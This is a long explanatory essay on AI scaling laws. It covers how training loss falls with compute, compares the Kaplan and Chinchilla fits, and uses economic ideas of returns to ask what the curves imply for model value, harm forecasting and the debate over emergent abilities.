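# What AI scaling curves imply about economic returns and dangerous capabilities

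## What a loss curve measures and what "returns" means

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula for how an AI model's error falls as its developer puts more resources into training. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Most of them relate error to compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. As compute increases, error falls along a smooth curve that slowly flattens. Investors study the curve for signs of whether bigger models will pay for themselves, and safety planners for signs of when models will be able to do serious harm. Both groups talk about "returns". Economists define the word in several precise ways, but people discussing AI often use it without saying which one they mean.

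### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy loss

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it processes a very large body of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point. To do this, it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. If the text is "The cat sat on the mat" and the model, given the first five words, assigns "mat" a probability of 0.25, its loss at that point is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The loss would be 4.6 at a probability of 0.01, 0.69 at 0.5, and zero at 1. The average loss over text that the developer kept out of training is called the cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss. It is measured in nats, named after the natural logarithm.

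Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. The loss is therefore the logarithm of perplexity, as the two formulas in Chang's lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, show. OpenAI's published figures use the term "log-perplexity" for this same cross-entropy loss.

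Loss values from two developers are hard to compare if they use different vocabularies to split text into tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) notes that some of the constants in its fitted laws depend on the vocabulary for this reason and have no fundamental meaning.

### The power law and its floor

When a developer divides compute sensibly between a larger model and more text, the loss follows a simple formula closely:

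L(C) = E + A·C^(−κ)

L is the loss and C is the training compute, measured in operations. Effective compute differs from C because it also includes gains from better algorithms. E is the loss floor, the error that no model could remove because text is never fully predictable. For example, "The cat sat on the" can end with "sofa" as well as "mat". *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) identifies the floor with the "entropy of natural text". The excess loss is the loss above the floor, L − E. A is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and κ (kappa), the scaling exponent, sets how fast the excess loss shrinks as C grows.

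With κ = 0.15, each doubling of compute multiplies the excess loss by 2^(−0.15), or about 0.90. An excess loss of 1.00 falls to 0.90, then to 0.81, then to 0.73. The percentage gain stays the same, but each step removes less than the last and costs twice as much. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(L − E) = log A − κ·log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −κ. Excess loss therefore looks straight on a graph with logarithmic axes. The straight line does not mean constant returns, because equal steps along the compute axis stand for ten, a hundred and a thousand times the original amount.

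In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) invert the formula to show that halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/κ) times the compute. Lowering κ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises that multiple from 32 to 1,024. They add that a single exponent describes one family of models over the interval in which it was measured.

The floor also affects the estimate of κ. A graph of the total loss, including the floor, flattens as the loss approaches E, so a straight line fitted to it is too shallow. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares fits with and without a floor for six models of increasing size from Pythia, a public family of language models. The two exponents differ by nearly a factor of two, and the fit without a floor has almost ten times the squared error. Subtracting the floor before fitting the line requires a very accurate value of E, especially for the largest models, whose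 excess loss is so small that a slight error in E distorts it badly.

### The fits of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns. The training text came from web pages linked on Reddit. They fitted power laws without a floor, although they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so doubling compute cut the total loss by a little over 3 percent. They also worked out how to divide additional compute between a larger model and more text. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on less than twice as much text.

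Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and reached a different recipe: parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested it by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. One of their three methods of estimation fitted this formula to the results:

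L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by training it on a limited amount of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training updates smaller over a run. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced Kaplan's result without the batch-size adjustment that had lowered the published exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. In one of their two datasets, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.84. They then corrected the set-up step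 by step. Counting the operations in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71, and shortening the warmup, an opening phase with a reduced learning rate, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the schedule to each run, as Hoffmann's explanation suggested, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other optimiser settings for each model size, without learning-rate decay, brought it to 0.50, Hoffmann's value.

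Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mainly by algebra. Kaplan's group had left embedding parameters out of its count. These parameters turn each token into a list of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song converted Hoffmann's formula to Kaplan's way of counting and restricted it to Kaplan's range of model sizes. This reproduced Kaplan's recipe, with an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 for model size. A fit without a floor also roughly reproduced his compute exponent, giving 0.066 to 0.069. Most of the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results therefore comes from which parameters they counted, how small their models were and whether they allowed for a floor.

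### One compute exponent from two

The exponents α and β determine κ. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. Halving the size penalty a/N^α takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters, and halving the text penalty b/D^β takes 2^(1/β) times the tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so halving both penalties takes 2^(1/α + 1/β) times the compute. Since the same quantity is 2^(1/κ),

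1/κ = 1/α + 1/β, which gives κ = αβ/(α + β)

Halving both penalties also takes less compute than any other way of halving their sum. When N and D minimise the loss for a given compute budget, α·a/N^α equals β·b/D^β, so the two penalties keep a fixed ratio as the budget grows. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gets the same κ by substituting the best N and D into the loss formula.

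With Hoffmann's exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens, halving the reducible loss requires 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the tokens. That takes about 90 times the compute, so κ, the exponent relating reducible loss to compute, is about 0.154.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised that figure in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. They obtained α = 0.35, β = 0.37 and E = 1.82, which makes κ about 0.18, so halving the excess loss takes about 47 times the compute. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. Rounding added to the error, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the text penalty by about 13 percent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann's fitted formula put the optimum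 at about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla itself used 20, following the other two methods. The corrected formula agrees with those methods, giving about 20 tokens per parameter.

The refit also raises the floor, which leaves less loss to remove. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the original formula gives a loss of 1.92, of which 0.23 is above the floor. The refit gives 1.97, of which only 0.16 is above the floor. On the refit, 47 times Chinchilla's compute would reduce the loss by about 0.08 nats, or 4 percent.

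More recent estimates of the exponents are lower. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lists values for three newer model families. Using those values in the formula for κ gives compute requirements several times larger than either figure for Chinchilla.

| Fit | α | β | κ | Compute needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | about 90 times |
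| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.180 | about 47 times |
| Newer family 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.114 | about 430 times |
| Newer family 2 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.112 | about 480 times |
| Newer family 3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.101 | about 960 times |

Exponents depend heavily on the fitting method, so the table does not show that scaling has become less powerful. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a compute exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one, from the same training runs. A two-phase curve gives about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. The choice among Hoffmann's three methods also matters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in the second and probably most popular method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget.

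Extrapolation widens the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. When extended far beyond the largest run, these curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Hoffmann's formula predicts less accurately as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted run grows. The general shape of the curve is well established, but any single value of κ, including the two for Chinchilla, is a rough guide to a run hundreds of times larger than those used to estimate it.

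### What economists mean by returns

Economists describe a firm by its production function, the rule that gives its output for any combination of inputs. Hao and Merrill introduce the idea with a pizzeria, which can also illustrate the various kinds of returns. Suppose the shop makes 10 × √(cooks × ovens) pizzas per hour and has four ovens.

| Cooks | Pizzas per hour | Added by the last cook | Average per cook |
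|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 6.4 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 44.7 | 4.7 | 8.9 |

The third column is the marginal product of a cook. A marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of an input while the other inputs stay the same. It falls with every cook, so the shop has diminishing returns to cooks. Returns would be constant if every cook added the same number of pizzas, and increasing if every cook added more than the one before. Output still grows when returns diminish, and even the fifth cook adds almost five pizzas an hour.

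Elasticity expresses the same relation as the percentage change in output for a 1 percent change in an input. In this shop the elasticity of output with respect to cooks is 0.5, so 1 percent more cooking time yields about 0.5 percent more pizza. When output is proportional to a power of an input, the elasticity is the exponent. An elasticity between 0 and 1 means diminishing returns, exactly 1 means constant returns, and above 1 means increasing returns.

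Returns to scale, by contrast, describe how output changes when every input grows by the same factor. The shop makes 40 pizzas an hour with four cooks and four ovens, and 80 with eight of each, so it has constant returns to scale even though it has diminishing returns to cooks alone. Returns to scale would be increasing if the larger kitchen let the cooks specialise and make 90, and decreasing if they got in each other's way and made only 70.

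Measuring returns in money introduces the distinction between marginal and average return. Suppose a pizza earns $5 after ingredients and a cook costs $30 an hour. Four cooks bring in $200 an hour, or $50 each, but the fourth adds only 5.4 pizzas, worth about $27, and so loses the shop about $3 an hour. The decision to hire one more cook depends on the marginal return, so an owner who looks at the average will hire too many.

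In a training run, the elasticity of excess loss with respect to compute is −κ, so with Hoffmann's exponents, 1 percent more compute removes about 0.15 percent of the excess loss. Parameters and tokens correspond to the cooks and ovens. Training a model of fixed size on more text shrinks the text penalty but not the size penalty. Kaplan and colleagues had already observed diminishing returns when either input grows alone. Doubling both takes four times the compute and, with Hoffmann's exponents, removes about a fifth of the excess loss. Even when the developer divides compute optimally between the two, each further unit removes fewer nats of loss than the last, so compute has diminishing returns by that measure.

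### From compute to value or harm

Nobody buys nats of loss, and nobody comes to harm from a low loss as such. Between a training budget and its consequences lies a chain:

compute → loss → task success → value or harm

More compute lowers the loss. A lower loss may let the model complete tasks that it failed before, and completed tasks may earn money, save labour or help somebody carry out an attack. Each step is a separate relation with its own elasticity, and a scaling law describes only the first. Lu calls it a "ratio law" because it relates changes in loss to changes in compute, without guaranteeing that a given budget will produce a given level of capability. Hao and Merrill model the profits of a company that trains language models. They treat the effect of scale on loss as established but say it is unclear how better models translate into revenue, so they had to assume how many customers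 each improvement in the model would win.

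## Why the same curve can show diminishing, constant or increasing returns

Developers have multiplied their training budgets year after year, although each extra unit of compute reduces loss by less than the one before. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that AI progress is impressive for the time it has taken but unimpressive for the resources it has used. The spending can still make sense if the value of models grows fast enough as they improve to outweigh the flattening of the loss curve, and such growth is possible.

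### Ord's scaling paradox

Ord begins with a chart that OpenAI published alongside its reasoning model o1 in 2024. Accuracy on a mathematics competition for elite high-school students rises in a roughly straight line with compute, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take such exponential growth in compute as a sign that a method relies on brute force. Compute grew similarly across the GPT series, with GPT-3 using about 70 times as much as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was visibly better than its predecessor, but Ord remarks that people in any other field would expect that from 70 times the resources.

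His main evidence is the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, with its compute exponent of 0.050. Ord defines accuracy as 1/L, the reciprocal of the loss, so accuracy grows as the twentieth root of compute. Turning this around gives

C ∝ (1/L)^20

Doubling accuracy, which means halving the loss, takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. On Kaplan's graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises by a factor of a million. This is easy to miss because both axes are logarithmic and each covers just enough range for the line to run from corner to corner. By the same method, Ord finds that the required text grows as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th.

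He adds that the results of Hoffmann's group look even worse because their curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, but a loss floor produces that bend. The million-fold figure refers to halving the total loss, which becomes impossible once the loss is below twice the floor. On Hoffmann's fit, halving the excess loss above the floor takes only about 90 times the compute.

Ord allows that scaling may still be a good investment. Developers could multiply their costs thousands of times before a large company could no longer afford them, and a system able to replace more than half of human labour would justify an enormous expense. He notes that financial returns may rise very quickly with technical quality. If they rise more than in proportion to resources, each additional dollar spent earns more than the last. That would explain a market with a few companies, each investing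 as much as it can. Profits from one model could then fund the next until power, chips or training data ran short. Ord presents this as a possibility and gives no revenue figures to support it.

### A flattening that developers had planned for

The economist Scott Sumner had raised a similar doubt on the blog Econlib in November 2024. He argued that someone who had absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks would not know even twice as much after reading a hundred more. He also cited a Bloomberg report that a new OpenAI model had fallen short of the company's hopes. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that AI researchers had long ago measured the diminishing returns and used the power laws to design their models. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," he wrote. He compared AI with computing in general, saying that the moon landings used less computation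 than a browser now uses to animate a small icon, yet computers matter far more today.

Gwern's reply shows that the flattening was no surprise, and Ord would agree, since he calls the scaling "poor but predictable". Because the scaling is predictable, a lab can use small training runs to estimate the loss of a large model before it commits the money. But the lab cannot infer what the model will earn from its loss, even if the forecast is correct. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is confident that the next models will have a lower loss, but less sure that their makers know how to profit from them.

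Gwern also distinguished ordinary flattening from a real shortfall. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the previous generation. If the next model used only ten times as much, modest gains would fit the scaling curve. With Hoffmann's exponents, ten times the compute removes 30 percent of the excess loss, and a hundred times removes 51 percent. In a real shortfall, the loss could be higher than forecast, or it could fall as forecast while benchmark scores stagnated, or the scores could rise while users found the model no more useful. A headline about "diminishing returns" could refer to any of these.

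### Value as a power of compute

A simple formula connects the loss curve to value. Quality, Q, is the inverse of the excess loss, so the scaling law becomes

Q = 1/(L − E) ∝ C^κ

Suppose that value, V, grows as a power of quality, V ∝ Q^m. The exponent m is the elasticity of value with respect to quality. Substituting the first relation into the second gives

V ∝ (C^κ)^m = C^(mκ)

One percent more compute raises quality by κ percent and value by mκ percent, because the two elasticities multiply. The value added by one more unit of compute is the derivative of V, which is proportional to mκ·C^(mκ − 1). Returns therefore diminish when mκ is below 1, stay constant when it equals 1 (where m = 1/κ), and increase when it is above 1.

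With Hoffmann's κ of 0.154 (0.1535 before rounding), ten times the compute raises quality 1.42-fold, whatever the model is for. The effect on value depends on m:

| m | Elasticity of value, mκ | Value after 10 times the compute | Value after 100 times the compute | Returns to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.42 times | 2.0 times | diminishing |
| 3 | 0.46 | 2.9 times | 8.3 times | diminishing |
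| about 6.5 | 1.00 | 10 times | 100 times | constant |
| 10 | 1.54 | 34 times | about 1,200 times | increasing |

An m of 6.5 requires customers to find a model ten times as valuable when its quality rises by 42 percent, or 90 times as valuable when its excess loss halves. That can happen where a slightly worse model is nearly useless. In Lambert's example, a task takes a thousand steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes the task in 36.8 percent of attempts, and one that is right 99.99 percent of the time completes it in 90 percent. Further improvement can add at most 10 percentage points, so m may be large over one range of quality and close to zero over the next. The formula then holds within each range, using that range's value of m.

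The result also depends on κ. Returns are constant when m is about 5.6 on the refit by Besiroglu's group, and when m is about 9.9 for the newer model family with the lowest exponents. A product with m = 8 would have an elasticity of 1.44 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. Two analysts who agreed on m could therefore disagree about whether returns are increasing or diminishing because they had fitted the loss curve differently.

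Increasing returns cannot last indefinitely. With m = 10, three tenfold increases in compute would multiply value about 40,000 times. A product that brought in $1 billion a year would bring in $40 trillion, roughly a third of the world's annual output. Well before that point, the supply of customers and valuable tasks would limit growth and lower m. Increasing returns also do not guarantee a profit at any particular scale, because profit depends on the cost of compute as well.

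### Altman's "super-exponential" value

A month after Ord's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Three Observations* (2025), on the economics of AI. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He also wrote that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature," and so saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

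Altman's logarithm is compatible with the scaling law. Quality Q is proportional to C^κ, so log Q equals κ·log C plus a constant. If "intelligence" means the logarithm of quality, Altman and Kaplan's group are describing the same curve on different scales.

Now suppose that value is exponential in intelligence, without the "super". Write intelligence as I = a·ln C and value as V = e^(bI), where a and b are constants. Then

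V = e^(ab·ln C) = C^(ab)

If intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute and value grows exponentially with intelligence, value grows as a power of compute. Returns to compute increase only if the exponent exceeds 1, which exponential value doesn't guarantee. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds one point of intelligence. If each point doubles value, value grows as C^0.30, where C is compute, and returns diminish sharply. Exponentially growing investment would then be a poor plan, because each tenfold increase in spending would only double value. If each point multiplies value by ten, returns are constant. If each point multiplies value by 30, value grows as C^1.48 and returns increase.

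Super-exponential value is a stronger claim, because the multiplier itself rises with each point of intelligence. Suppose the first point doubles the value, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and so on, while each point still requires ten times the compute. Value grows more slowly than compute for the first three points and faster from the fourth, when the multiplier reaches 16. Value per unit of compute is still below its starting level after five points, when value has risen about 33,000-fold on 100,000 times the compute. It passes that level only after the sixth, when value has risen about 2.1 million-fold on 1 million times the compute. Value never outpaces compute if the multiplier levels off below ten, but it must eventually do so if the multiplier keeps rising without limit. We can't tell from the claim alone how much compute that would take.

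Altman gives no figures for value. Testing his claim would require estimates of value at three or more levels of compute, because two levels give only one elasticity, which can't show whether elasticity is rising. An analyst would also have to separate the effect of better models from that of cheaper ones. Altman notes that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, and that lower prices lead to much more use, which alone could make revenue grow quickly. Lambert complains more generally that some believers in artificial general intelligence make claims without mathematical support, for example that test results improve exponentially with logarithmic increases in compute.

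Socioeconomic value also differs from a developer's income. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people now think little about transistor companies. If AI follows that path, society could get increasing returns to compute while investors in the labs get diminishing returns.

### How the unit changes the verdict

The formula for value uses quality as a stepping stone, but many arguments about scaling stop at quality and ask whether *that* shows diminishing returns. The answer then depends on the unit. Consider a hypothetical developer who adds compute in equal amounts and tests each new model on the same benchmark:

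| Units of compute | Score | Halvings of the error rate | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 3 to 1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 3 | 7 to 1 |

The score rises by 25 points and then by 12.5, so returns measured by score diminish. Each step halves the error rate, so returns measured that way are constant. The odds rise by 2 and then by 4, so returns measured by odds increase. All three columns rank the models in the same order, and anyone can calculate one column from another.

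The same ambiguity affects the loss. Ord's measure of accuracy, 1/L, can never exceed 1/E, whereas quality, 1/(L − E), has no ceiling. Along Hoffmann's fitted curve, ten times Chinchilla's compute cuts the excess loss from 0.23 to 0.16 and the total from 1.92 to 1.85, so quality rises by 42 percent but 1/L rises by less than 4 percent. If we instead defined quality as (1/L)^20, Kaplan's curve would show constant returns to compute.

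The choice of quality measure doesn't change what a model earns. At Chinchilla's loss, the elasticity of 1/L with respect to compute is κ·(L − E)/L, or about 0.018. For a product whose value is proportional to compute, the elasticity of value with respect to quality (m) is 6.5 if quality is measured as 1/(L − E), and about 54 at Chinchilla's loss if it is measured as 1/L. Changing the measure shifts the two elasticities in opposite directions and leaves their product the same. Ord's twentieth power is therefore weak evidence about financial returns until somebody measures how value depends on 1/L.

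Recent figures from OpenAI show how much the measures can differ in practice. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between those two models, 1/L rises 1.3-fold. Quality would rise 1.9-fold if the floor for OpenAI's test data were 0.5, and 2.4-fold if it were 0.6.

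OpenAI's chart doesn't show returns to compute, because its horizontal axis is the date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical books on language models, asks for a version with training compute on that axis. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This sevenfold acceleration could have happened even with diminishing returns to compute, if OpenAI increased its compute quickly enough or found better training methods.

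The loss also doesn't reflect some improvements that customers notice. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of the company's progress between them came from post-training. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so the pretraining loss cannot reflect it.

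An elasticity compares percentage changes, so it has no fixed meaning for a capability score whose zero is arbitrary. The best-known capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, and its builders chose where to put zero and how large to make a point. On this index, o3 scores 149 and GPT-4o scores 127, a difference of 17 percent. Adding 100 to every score would shrink the difference to 10 percent without changing anything about the models, so the 17 percent doesn't measure how much more capable o3 is.

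The gaps between scores also depend on a modelling choice. The index assumes that a model's result on each benchmark rises along an S-shaped logistic curve with the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. With this curve, the gaps between successive hypothetical models in the table are 1.10 and 0.85 units, so returns diminish slightly. A different S-shaped curve could fit the results about as well and space the models differently.

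The two kinds of measure diverged in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster than before while the Epoch index and another measure, the MCI, stayed on trend. To explain the gap, the evaluation group METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

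### Does capability have a natural scale?

These examples suggest that "returns in capability" has no definite meaning, because general capability has no natural scale. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but saying that returns diminish means saying that the second improvement was smaller than the first, which requires a scale on which equal intervals stand for equal amounts. Calculating an elasticity also requires a true zero. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that supplies such a scale, as the theory of heat did for temperature. Early thermometers ranked hot and cold reliably, but "twice as hot" had no meaning until that theory supplied an absolute zero.

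This objection also applies to the loss, even though it has a true zero and a definite unit, because the loss measures prediction rather than capability. Pachocki argues that progress in prediction, or equivalently in compressing data, is the key to understanding advances in AI. Raschka notes that log-perplexity still tracks perceived performance closely, but stresses that it does not measure success at tasks. A close correlation would justify ranking models by their loss, but it would not show that a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 improves capability as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.7.

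People can still often compare large gaps without an exact scale. Few would deny that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was bigger than the step from GPT-4 to a minor update. But such judgements are too coarse to show whether an elasticity is above or below 1.

Consequences are easier to measure than capability because they have true zeros and can be added up. A product that nobody buys has zero revenue, and two contracts worth $1 million each are worth $2 million together. Working hours saved, money stolen and people injured can be counted in the same way. An investor can therefore ask how revenue responds to compute, and a safety planner can ask how expected injuries respond, without first deciding how intelligent a model is.

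These units have limitations. Revenue leaves out benefits that users receive for free. The time a model saves on a task depends on the user, and may be four hours for a novice but only one for an expert. The worst harms are rare, so planners have to estimate their probability instead of counting past cases. The same model can also show diminishing returns in one unit and increasing returns in another. If ten times the compute doubled a developer's revenue and raised the public's expected losses from cyberattacks 20-fold, the elasticities would be 0.30 and 1.30, so returns would be diminishing for revenue and increasing for harm.

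## From lower loss to completed tasks

A small fall in loss affects some tasks far more than others. A model may go from failing almost every long sum to getting most of them right, while its reading comprehension score hardly changes. Anyone deciding on a training run needs to know when such jumps happen and whether tests on smaller models can predict them.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

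*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. It defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models got almevery three-digit addition and subtraction wrong until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their accuracy jumped. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at about five times that compute. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM, a Google model of the same general design, later beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

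If abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones can too, so the finding mattered to people working on AI safety. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has n tokens and the model gives each correct token the probability q = e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its loss on that token. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

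P = q^n = e^(−nℓ)

For an answer of five tokens:

| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.36 | 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

When a model's accuracy per token rises from 50 to 70 percent, a five-token answer contains one fewer wrong token on average. A rise from 70 to 90 percent removes one more, but it increases the chance of a perfect answer by 42 percentage points, compared with 14 for the first rise. A researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers therefore sees a jump. If the test has few questions, the slow early improvement also looks like a flat line at zero.

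Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, the ability to produce long answers appeared suddenly. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly, and with more test questions even the smallest model beat chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that annotators had identified there occurred under two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared.

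Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models that still scored close to chance. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer has no steps to get partly right.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

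Later experiments partly supported that doubt. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more text. On eight of the tests, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of math word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

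The researchers rescored both sets of exam questions with continuous metrics. The probability that models assigned to the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell below the threshold, then rose. The Brier score began improving at losses slightly above the threshold, but Du's group notes that this score can improve without any progress on the task. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and vocabulary, so a developer with different data could not use it as a warning level.

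Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which determines their starting values and the order of the training data. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models fell into two clusters instead of spreading evenly. The clusters remained under a continuous metric based on the worst token in each answer. A developer who trains one model of each size might therefore mistake a lucky seed for an effect of scale.

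The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported sharp transitions but not all, since they also occur in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. Researchers don't yet know how many of these transitions reflect a real change of mechanism. An earlier survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail metric but gradual under a finer one.

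The finer metric is more useful for forecasting because it can reveal progress before the first success. The right metric for measuring returns depends on how the output is used. A bookkeeper who needs a correct total gains nothing from a sum with one wrong digit instead of three, so the jump in exact matches is also a jump in value. A teacher marking the same sum, however, might give partial credit.

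### When an S-curve gives increasing returns

Even a real jump does not guarantee increasing returns to compute. A convenient model of a jump is the logistic curve, in which the odds of success grow as a power of compute:

P/(1 − P) = (C/C₅₀)^b

P is the chance of success, C is the compute, C₅₀ is the amount of compute at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is the steepness of the curve. Here are two tasks that both reach 50 percent at four units of compute:

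| Units of compute | Success with b = 1 | Added by last unit | Success with b = 2 | Added by last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0 | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 13.3 | 20.0% | 14.1 |
| 3 | 42.9% | 9.5 | 36.0% | 16.0 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 7.1 | 50.0% | 14.0 |
| 5 | 55.6% | 5.6 | 61.0% | 11.0 |
| 6 | 60.0% | 4.4 | 69.2% | 8.2 |

With b = 1, every unit adds less than the one before. With b = 2, the gains grow at first and then shrink. The general rule comes from the derivative of the curve, dP/dC = b·P(1 − P)/C, which rises as long as

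P < (b − 1)/(2b)

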